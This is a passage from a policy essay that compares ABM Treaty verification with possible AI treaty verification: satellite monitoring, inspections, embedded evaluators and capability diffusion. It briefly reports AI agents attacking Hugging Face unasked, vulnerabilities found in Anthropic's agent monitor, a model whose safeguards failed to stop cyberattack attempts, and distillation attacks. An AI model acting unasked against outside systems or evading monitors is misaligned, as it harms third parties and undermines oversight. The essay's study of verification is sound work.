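Most estimates are less precise than that. Epoch AI believes its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time, so a site it puts at 1,000 megawatts probably has between about 710 and 1,400. In theory, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two. The analysts once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building that could not plausibly use that much. Estimates of computing capacity are even less certain, because analysts usually have to guess the type of chip from what the owner has been buying.

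Satellites are better at checking what a builder has declared. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, gives an example from Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures of a new data centre were complete. Images from earlier that month show that part of the building had no foundations yet, and the steel was still unfinished in August.

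Aerial photographs have also shown a company exceeding a numerical limit. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, its older site in Memphis, but photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A treaty limit on generators or cooling towers could be monitored in much the same way, though an aircraft would need permission to fly over a rival's territory.

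Unannounced sites are harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that its survey covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Sites below 100 megawatts are the most likely to escape notice, and together they could hold a great deal of capacity. The survey also relies on news reports, building permits and company statements, which a government would not provide for a secret project. FAS thinks satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. The major powers have better satellites than the ones Epoch AI hires, and spies as well, so they should do better than the public survey, though it is hard to say how much better.

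Some data centres are hard to spot even though nobody has tried to hide them. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. In China, substations are often indoors. The ABM Treaty's ban on deliberate concealment expressly allowed each side to continue its current construction practices. An AI treaty that copied that wording would also allow China's indoor substations.

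Even so, Epoch AI has been able to study Chinese sites. Its *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and chip supply data to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about one-eighteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### What the building does not reveal

A photograph of a data centre shows roughly how much computing it can do, but not what it is computing. FAS notes that once a site is running, there may be little to see except vehicles, which show only that staff are probably there. Drones with thermal cameras can help establish whether the hardware is on, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

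Knowing that a site belonged to an AI developer's research division would not help much in detecting a forbidden training run. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of three AI companies' models used only a minority of the companies' research and development compute. Most of a developer's other research would look the same from above as a forbidden run.

A rule about where data centres can be built would not help either. The ABM Treaty's siting rule worked because a radar needs a line of sight to its target, so its location and orientation limit what it can do. A data centre in Inner Mongolia can train the same model as one in Beijing.

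A developer can also change what a data centre does without building anything. xAI first trained its Grok models at Colossus 1, according to Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech*, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the site's user. A satellite could not have recorded that change. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The users of many other sites are secret. If companies can quietly change tenants for commercial reasons, a government could reassign a commercial site to a forbidden project just as quietly.

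Developers can also split a training run among several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained across multiple clusters. Eleven 95-megawatt sites have more total power than a one-gigawatt site, but each would fall below the roughly 100-megawatt threshold at which Epoch AI includes a data centre. Daley calls distribution across firms or countries a problem of accounting and attribution. Someone would have to discover that separate computations, each legal, belonged to the same run.

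### How much warning each would give

New data centres go up faster than the big radars did. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in less than two years, though GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years. A rival would learn of the work early because low-resolution satellite images, available about every three days according to Epoch AI, show land being cleared for a large site. Epoch AI also assumes that fitting out a building usually takes about 150 days after the roof is finished, so an observer who missed the start would still have some notice.

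There is less warning when the building already exists. According to xAI's website, as quoted in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investors' report, the company installed Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory in 122 days after being told that a data centre would take 24 months. The cooling equipment and power supply would still be visible, but an observer would have only four months to notice them and work out what they meant.

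A training run in a working data centre requires no construction. One H100 is rated at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision developers generally use for training. If the chips at Colossus 2 were busy 40 per cent of the time, as in the previous section's example, the whole site would complete 10^26 operations in about a day and 10^27 in ten days. The much smaller Huawei site would need about 18 days for 10^26 and six months for 10^27. A developer would rarely give a whole site to one run, but a tenth of Colossus 2 would complete 10^26 operations in ten days. Longer runs are possible, but Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense.

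| Route to breakout | Visible to satellites? | Time available to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Large phased-array radars | Yes | Several years |
| New data centre on empty land | Yes | About 1 to 3.6 years |
| Existing building fitted with chips | Partly, from cooling and power equipment | As little as 4 months |
| Training run in a working data centre | No | None from satellites; the run may take days or months |

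These times matter only in relation to how long a response takes. A state that saw its rival building radars in the 1970s had enough time to produce more missiles, even though that took years. A state with large data centres could respond to a forbidden training run with its own within days, so it would need much less warning. But it would still have to know about the run, and it could not learn that from satellites. Daley argues that a state that finds out only after the model has been trained and copied has gained "information, not a warning".

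Satellite monitoring could still limit how far a cheating government got. If a treaty froze the construction of large data centres, a government that broke its limits on training would have to use its existing capacity or risk being seen building more. This would constrain it more if each new model needed a larger site, but Anthropic's recent models took less compute than outsiders had assumed.

A freeze on data centre construction would also allow computing capacity to grow inside existing buildings. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. This implies that computing per watt at the largest sites has been rising by roughly 40 per cent a year. An owner could therefore replace old chips with new ones and gain capacity at a similar rate without adding cooling towers.

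### What national technical means could check

National technical means could help verify an AI treaty's rules on large facilities, especially a ban on new ones or a duty to declare them. Such rules would resemble the ABM Treaty's limits on radars. Power limits would need a wide margin for error. If a treaty capped each site at 500 megawatts, an estimate of 600 would be weak evidence of a violation, since the true figure could easily be 450. A site estimated at 700 would probably be over the limit, since it could comply only if the estimate were too high by a factor of at least 1.4. The parties could take ambiguous cases to a body like the Standing Consultative Commission.

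The two sides would also have to decide how small a site the treaty should cover. A threshold of 100 megawatts would be fairly easy to check but would give both an incentive to build 95-megawatt sites. A lower threshold would cover more of the world's chips, but also many ordinary-looking buildings that analysts cannot reliably tell apart in satellite images.

Satellites alone could not enforce a limit on training runs, because existing data centres can carry out large runs with no outward sign. A government would also need information from inside the sites, and would use satellites mainly to identify which buildings to ask about.

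## Dual use and the need to inspect inside

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with the ABM Treaty without entering each other's buildings. ABM equipment was easy to tell apart from anything civilian, but it resembled other military equipment that both sides meant to keep. The common explanation, that ABM hardware had a single purpose while a data centre has many, is therefore about half right.

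### Equipment that could do an ABM job

Both countries had air-defence missiles for shooting down bombers. They worked much like ABM interceptors, with a radar to find the target and a launcher to fire a guided missile at it. A long-range warhead flies far higher and faster than a bomber, so an ordinary air-defence missile would have had little chance of hitting a warhead. But a government could improve its missiles over the years, and the Soviet Union had far more of them than the 100 interceptors the treaty allowed at each site.

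The uses of radars overlapped even more. Early-warning radars could help a missile defence. So could radars for tracking satellites, because satellites and warheads both coast through space on predictable paths.

Civilian technologies that resembled ABM systems caused less trouble. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares the military and civilian forms of 24 technologies. The closest civilian counterparts to air defences are air-traffic radars and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments to high altitudes. NASA built some sounding rockets from the leftover boosters of a retired air-defence missile. But sounding rockets are much simpler than guided missiles, need little ground equipment, and would be slow to turn into weapons. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the negotiating record shows little concern on either side about telling ABM systems from civilian radars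 or rockets.

In 1972, it was difficult to distinguish between two kinds of military equipment, anti-ballistic missile systems and air defences. Neither government was going to give up its air defences to make the distinction clearer.

### Article VI and testing "in an ABM mode"

The State Department told the President that the treaty did not restrict air defences, space tracking or intelligence gathering as such. Article VI restricted what each side could do with the equipment. Besides the siting rule for early-warning radars, it barred each side from giving its non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the capability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode".

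The promise about capability was hard to check. A satellite can photograph an air-defence missile on its launcher, but the photograph does not show how well the missile's guidance would work against an incoming warhead.

ABM tests were easier to observe. Engineers can't rely on an interceptor that nobody has fired at a realistic target, and a realistic test takes place in the open air, where the other side's sensors can follow it. In a unilateral statement during the negotiations, the American delegation gave examples of what it would count as testing in an ABM mode. These included firing a missile at a target that flew like a strategic ballistic missile, and firing one to an altitude where air defences would have no targets. An observer could recognise either without knowing what the owner intended.

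Article II gave each side a reason to avoid such a test. It defined ABM interceptors to include any missile "of a type" that either side tested in an ABM mode after signing the treaty, and the launchers for that missile became ABM launchers. If a country had 1,000 launchers for one type of air-defence missile and fired a single missile of that type at a strategic target, all 1,000 would become ABM launchers, ten times the number allowed at a site. The country could not argue that it had improved only the missile it tested.

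The rule did not restrict ordinary military work. Each side could still test air-defence missiles against aircraft and real ABM components at the agreed ranges.

Vaynman and Volpe point out that the ABM Treaty never defined where "strategic" missiles ended and shorter-range "theatre" missiles began, so the two sides could disagree about whether a defence against shorter-range missiles was legal.

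### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe argue that "dual use" covers two separate properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a prohibited use of a technology from a permitted one. They judge it by comparing how the military and civilian versions look, how they are developed, where they are deployed, and how fast one could be converted into the other. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in a state's civilian economy and military. It is high when the technology has many uses and is cheap enough to spread into more.

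Low distinguishability means a government has to look closely to catch cheating, and high integration means a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. States have often managed when they faced only one of these problems. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so nuclear inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little about the country's army or the rest of its economy. Ships have many military and commercial uses, and an inspector in a shipyard could learn a great deal. But in the 1920s a government could tell a battleship from a freighter by its guns and armour, so the naval treaties of the time did without inspectors.

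When a technology's military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones, and it is highly integrated into the military and the civilian economy, inspections are necessary but dangerous to the country that allows them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles: intercontinental missiles since about 1970 | No inspections, or restricted ones: warships, air defences (including ABM systems) |
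| Hard to distinguish | Intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | The dead zone: biotechnology, cyber weapons, AI |

Vaynman and Volpe treat ABM systems as part of air defence, which armies use almost everywhere and which shares its radar technology with airports, weather services and farms. This is why the table doesn't group ABM systems with intercontinental missiles, as the usual argument would. A long-range interceptor by itself has far fewer uses and would probably belong one column to the left. In either column, a government can verify limits with its own intelligence.

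Biotechnology is in the dead zone because dangerous organisms are microscopic, many have peaceful uses, and they can be grown with ordinary industrial equipment. Biotechnology is also used throughout medicine, farming and food production. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no standing system for verifying compliance. Daley cautions that technology was only part of the reason, because talks on such a system also ran into disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

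AI resembles biotechnology on both counts. A model that plans deliveries for a shop and one that plans them for an army may run on the same chips, and any difference is in the code and weights. Converting one to the other may require no new equipment. Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, although they leave both out of their main data because neither is a weapon. They expect AI to fall into the same category.

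Three years later, commercial investment has made AI's integration more obvious. Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's survey, serves two AI developers and a coding company. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own some of the other large sites, sell services to much of the world. An inspector checking one of their buildings for a forbidden training run would be working where many other businesses keep their data.

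AI talks could fail as the superpowers' three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons did. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific one from a weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft designed to reach and fix a satellite could also have been used to wreck one. During the talks, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The United States refused, but could find no way to let the Soviet Union verify that the Shuttle was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

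The dead zone is a pattern in only five of the 24 technologies, however, and states may have declined to limit some of those five for other reasons. For example, there has been little demand for a treaty on motor vehicles.

How easily military technology can be told apart from civilian technology can also change. In 1964 the superpowers could not agree to freeze their missile forces, partly because long-range missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s most of the missiles were in underground silos, which no space programme used, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Governments could try something similar with AI by requiring developers to do their largest training runs in dedicated buildings, away from customers and intelligence agencies. The buildings would still look like any other data centre from above, but they would contain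 fewer unrelated secrets.

### How much an inspector can safely see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states seldom accept enough inspection to make a deal work. Access that proves compliance may also show a rival where a country is weak. In the paper's mathematical model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. In a "closed" deal, the watcher relies on its own satellites and spies. In an "open" deal, the watched state also admits inspectors or hands over information.

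A closed deal works if the state tempted to cheat expects to lose more by being caught than it could gain. Leaving out the discount on future pay-offs, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the deal's total value to the two sides, and therefore the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheat would gain by arming successfully instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because the watcher detects it or because it succeeds and becomes obvious.

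Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the watcher must be able to detect at least 22 per cent of unfinished attempts. If a state can cheat faster, and its chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the required detection rate almost triples, to about 63 per cent.

By this reasoning, the ABM Treaty did not need very close monitoring. Cheating on a scale that mattered would have taken years, because a country-wide defence needed big radars. The treaty also allowed some interceptors. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden weapons change less when the other side already has many. Similarly, a dozen extra interceptors around Moscow would have made little difference to an American force of more than a thousand missiles. Coe and Vaynman class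 the 1972 agreements as a closed deal, made possible by better unilateral monitoring.

A limit on AI training runs needs closer monitoring than a limit on anti-ballistic missile systems, because an existing data centre can complete a large run quickly and satellites cannot detect it. Governments cannot monitor such a limit well enough on their own, so a deal would have to allow inspections. These must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

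The model also shows that if inspections revealed compliance and nothing else, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This is a strong reason to look for inspection methods that keep secrets safe. But the result assumes that arming is purely an expense, which both sides would be glad to avoid, whereas training AI models can also make money.

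### Daley's case of declared training runs

Daley applies this trade-off to his test case, an agreement in which the United States and China declare training runs above a threshold in advance. Undeclared runs of that size would be illegal, but each side could still build whatever it liked, so the agreement would provide warning without limiting capability.

National law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive narrow reports of chip use and check them against chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could request access to the site under agreed restrictions. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

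Daley does not claim that the two governments want this. Each would have to expect the other to keep developing AI anyway, and would have to doubt that a short lead would become permanent dominance. A government that thought it was about to win outright would have no reason to give its rival a warning.

Even if both states wanted the agreement, checking that a training run had stayed below the threshold might require information about the number of chips, how they were connected, how busy they were, the traffic between them and the training work itself. A rival could use the same information to learn how fast a country can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Narrower reports also give away information, since a series of totals may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a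 record of breakdowns may reveal how reliable a country's computers are. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival may later deduce from stored data using better AI systems.

Daley argues that these fears could feed on themselves:

1. A government fears spying, so it restricts access.
2. Restricted access leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying.
3. The rival's politicians and officials, some of whom oppose the agreement anyway, use the doubt to demand stricter proof.
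4. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Analytical tools that detect a forbidden training run more reliably would also extract more secrets from the same data. A government may therefore hand over less data when its rival's tools improve.

According to Coe and Vaynman, something like this happened in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so American intelligence took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment. The remaining doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion.

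The superpowers had a milder version of the problem in 1963. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspectors.

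But countries can sometimes escape this loop, because access can build confidence if the first steps go well. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest verification system for each of the three main kinds of nuclear treaty grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles. They even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. None of the three systems has had a known major failure, although few countries have tried to cheat.

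Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training need not be harder than the verification nuclear diplomats have already achieved. This seems to underestimate the problem of secrecy. Governments could admit inspectors to nuclear sites partly because those sites did little besides nuclear work, whereas a large data centre may do work for a whole economy.

### Ways to prove compliance and reveal less

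Daley thinks any monitoring system should be "filterable", meaning that inspectors can extract the one fact the treaty concerns and the inspected state can verify what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise by the inspectors to ignore everything else would not be enough. The main proposals differ in what does the filtering.

**Chip-use records.** The simplest proposal is for data centres to log how much computing each customer or project uses and give inspectors a summary. Companies already measure their own computing, but a rival government would need confidence that the log was complete and unaltered, and the summary would have to be consistent with an independent count of chips. No working system of this kind exists between the United States and China. In a 2026 report, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the American government use its talks on AI with China to "prepare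 verification measures", and that national AI institutes work together on the technical side.

With **cryptographic attestation**, the chip itself would produce a signed statement of what it had done, which others could check but not forge. Cryptographers can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could prove that a run used fewer than 10^26 operations without revealing the exact number or anything about the model.

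In 2023 Baker judged it plausible that chips could do this while protecting their users' secrets, but said the idea needed more research. Someone would also have to inspect the chips to make sure the mechanism was present and intact. By Baker's rough calculation, these inspections would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less.

Progress since then has been limited. Daley reports that recent work has measured and reduced information leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state, which might combine thousands of individually harmless answers with intelligence it has gathered itself. A proof also covers only the chips that take part, so a treaty would still need a way to account for the others.

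**Embedded evaluators.** The third proposal relies on people and has advanced the furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would confirm that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei considers this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

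The proposal came after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside testing could not have caught the problem. Testers have typically received a model shortly before its public release, but this behaviour arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also cannot reveal whether the company monitors all of its internal use of AI.

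The following month, Anthropic began giving independent evaluators inside access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company has given employee-like access to a team from the evaluation group METR and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

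There is already some evidence that people with this kind of access can find vulnerabilities. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had discovered several new ones during three weeks of attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

Evaluators like these could be the filter Daley wants. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and names compute and training information as commercially sensitive. A rival government would need roughly that information to check a limit on training runs. The evaluators can look at the secret figures and publish only a conclusion, as an accountant does with a company's books.

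So far, though, the arrangement is between an American company and evaluators it chose to admit. It has not been tested on a company determined to deceive its evaluators. Beijing would have no particular reason to believe an American non-profit's report on an American company, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese equivalent. An international version would need evaluators whom both governments trusted, or teams from each side working in the other's laboratories. The second option would revive the fear of spying in its strongest form.

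Daley recommends starting on the technical questions before there is a treaty. Laboratories, chip makers and government agencies could test what each method detects, what confidential information it exposes and how quickly it gives warning. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions long before governments agreed to ban them. That took two decades, and Daley warns that there will be far less time with AI.

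### An AI version of "tested in an ABM mode"

Article VI suggests that a rule for dual-use technology can leave the technology legal and ban a particular use of it. Vaynman and Volpe likewise suggest that when a technology falls in the dead zone, governments may do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities. But they warn that a government may then discover a violation only after the damage is done. The ABM rule mostly avoided this problem because it banned testing, which came well before a working defence.

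The international ban on blinding lasers is a more recent model. It covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but, as *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* explains, sets no limit on a laser's power or any other technical property. States have kept to the ban so far, but their compliance is modest evidence for this model, because the same article argues that states find it easiest to give up weapons that are not especially valuable to them.

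For AI, the two governments might agree that neither party shall train an AI model to break into or disrupt the systems that control nuclear weapons. Both have an interest in such a rule, since each would be alarmed to find the other doing this. The rule is also narrow. A broader ban on training models to find security flaws would be unworkable, because companies do that every day to fix the flaws.

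The drafters would still face a problem with testing. The ABM Treaty banned the test itself, but responsible AI developers deliberately test their models for dangerous abilities, and a treaty should not discourage this. The AI rule would have to let developers measure whether a model had a forbidden ability and ban only training that improved that ability. The model attempts the task and the result is recorded in both cases, but in training the developer also uses the result to adjust the weights.

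Permitted and prohibited AI training could look identical from outside the building, which is where the comparison with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is weakest. A missile test had to happen in the sky, whereas training happens on a computer. Only someone with access to the training tasks, the rewards and the records of changes to the weights could tell whether the training was permitted. Evaluators embedded in a company could do this if the company cooperated.

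A similar ban for AI would also cover less of the danger. Air-defence crews could not rely on shooting down warheads unless somebody had practised it, so banning practice limited the ability. But a model can pick up a dangerous ability from general training. One that has learned to find flaws in ordinary software may be able to attack a military system it has never seen, even though its developer broke no rule. The treaty would therefore need something like the other promise in Article VI, which concerned capability. It could require developers to test powerful models for the named function and restrict any that perform it well.

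The "of a type" clause would carry over well to AI. If a developer trained a model for the forbidden function, the treaty could ban that model, every copy of it and every later model built from its weights, without anyone having to count the copies. Finding the copies would be a separate problem, and evaluators would need records of which models were built from which.

Some exceptions would be hard to avoid. A government might want to train a model to attack a replica of its own nuclear control system, to find weak points before an enemy did. The ABM Treaty handled a similar need by letting each side test ABM components at agreed ranges, and an AI treaty could allow this work at declared sites. But a model that had learned to attack one country's system might be useful against another's.

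The rule would therefore be easiest to enforce where a violation is least likely. A commercial AI company has little reason to train a model to attack nuclear controls, and could let evaluators confirm that it was not doing so. A military or intelligence agency has more reason to train one, and would be least willing to let a rival's inspectors examine its computers.

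## How fast each technology spreads

A treaty between two governments is enough to limit a technology only if no other country matters much. Missile defence met that condition in 1972, when only the United States and the Soviet Union had begun to build strategic systems. Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons but lacked the means to build a defence against either superpower. Even fifty interceptors in one of these countries would have made little difference to the superpowers.

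Each defence also belonged to a government. Companies made the radars and interceptors under contract, but no company could set up its own missile defence, or sell one abroad without permission, so nobody else could continue the work once the two governments had agreed to stop.

### Article IX

The limit on interceptors at each country's own sites would not have stopped the United States from putting some in Western Europe, or the Soviet Union from supplying some to Poland. Article IX prevented both by banning deployment abroad and transfers to other countries.

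Designs are easier to pass on than interceptors, so the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* extended the ban to blueprints. The extension covered only blueprints "specially worked out" for building ABM systems, such as drawings for an ABM launcher, and not general material such as a radar textbook.

The promise not to transfer missile defences was easy to make, since neither side was planning to give them away. In April 1972 the American delegation stated that Article IX set no precedent for offensive weapons, whose transfer it called "a far more complex issue". The United States had sold Britain missiles for its nuclear submarines, and presumably wanted to remain free to do so again.

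### Four ways AI capability spreads

AI developers, by contrast, make money by selling access to their technology, and some release the technology itself for free. Capability spreads from them to others in four main ways.

Publication is the oldest way AI capabilities spread. Researchers describe how to design and train models in papers that anyone can read, and no government can take back a method once it is published. The 1972 treaty's wording would cover few of these papers, because most describe general techniques, as the radar textbook did. A treaty could cover a laboratory's unpublished method for making its best model, which is much closer to a blueprint.

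Developers also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests. A transfer ban could apply to open-weight releases, because each is a deliberate act by a known company, often announced in advance. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. Neither government had any authority over a Chinese company, and the release went ahead. A treaty with China could have allowed a decision on whether to block the release, but only before it happened,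 because nobody can recall a file from everyone who has downloaded it.

Theft is harder for a treaty to deal with, because a country can keep its promise not to share a technology and still have it stolen. Amazon's Ergo model has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would take up roughly a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The treaty could require developers to guard their weights, but checking this would mean showing a rival's inspectors how the security worked, and the rival may be the most likely thief. Even after recovering stolen weights, police could never be sure they had found every copy, a problem they would not have with a stolen interceptor.

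The fourth way, distillation, needs no access to the weights. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which might not look suspicious for a busy customer.

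Distillation has no counterpart in missile defence, because nobody could learn to build an interceptor just by watching one fly. A transfer ban could require developers to check who their customers are, or to hide the parts of an answer that are most useful for training. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to hide such material by preventing users from editing the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. A complete ban would have to stop developers from selling answers at all.

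| Route | Could a transfer ban reach it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Only before publication | No |
| Released weights | Yes, before release | No |
| Stolen weights | No, but a duty to guard them might help | Not with any certainty |
| Training on another model's outputs | Partly, through checks on customers | No, but the supplier can refuse further access |

### Chinese models inside American companies

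A 2026 congressional investigation showed how little a government may know about downloaded weights, even in its own country. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them, so there were no invoices or customs records from which anyone could count the models in use.

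The committees' Republican chairmen compare these models with the Chinese firm Huawei's equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks. They consider AI models harder to trace, because users can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

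They worry mainly about dependence on China and are arguing for a political position, but their practical findings matter for any treaty. If the American government needs new paperwork to find out which models American companies run, it could not verify that China had withdrawn a model.

### How far behind the followers are

How much this matters depends on how old a capability is when it reaches everyone. Analysts disagree about the delay, partly because they measure different things. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks for the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates, including one for hacking alone. CAISI, the American testing institute, uses some tests with secret questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong,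 separates secret tests from public ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the British institute's figures for hacking.

| Source | Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model (Chinese) and closed models | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model and closed models | 177 days |
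| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, secret tests | 8–10 months |
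| CAISI, May 2026 | China's DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months (range 4–14) |

The longer delay on secret tests suggests that some open-weight models do well on public tests partly because their developers could train on similar questions. The delay also varies by field. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models then available at one kind of web programming. But when the British and American institutes gave it a simulated company network to attack, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

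The House chairmen argue that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which was too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Epoch AI puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, so the chairmen may be overstating the change. A treaty would have trouble keeping up with either lag, since formal negotiations on the ABM Treaty alone took two and a half years.

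These estimates compare models that the public can use. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka points out, so the delay between a capability's first appearance and its general release is probably somewhat longer. Even so, it is far shorter than the delay in missile defence, where no third country built a strategic ABM system in the thirty years that the treaty lasted.

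### Chips as the thing to control

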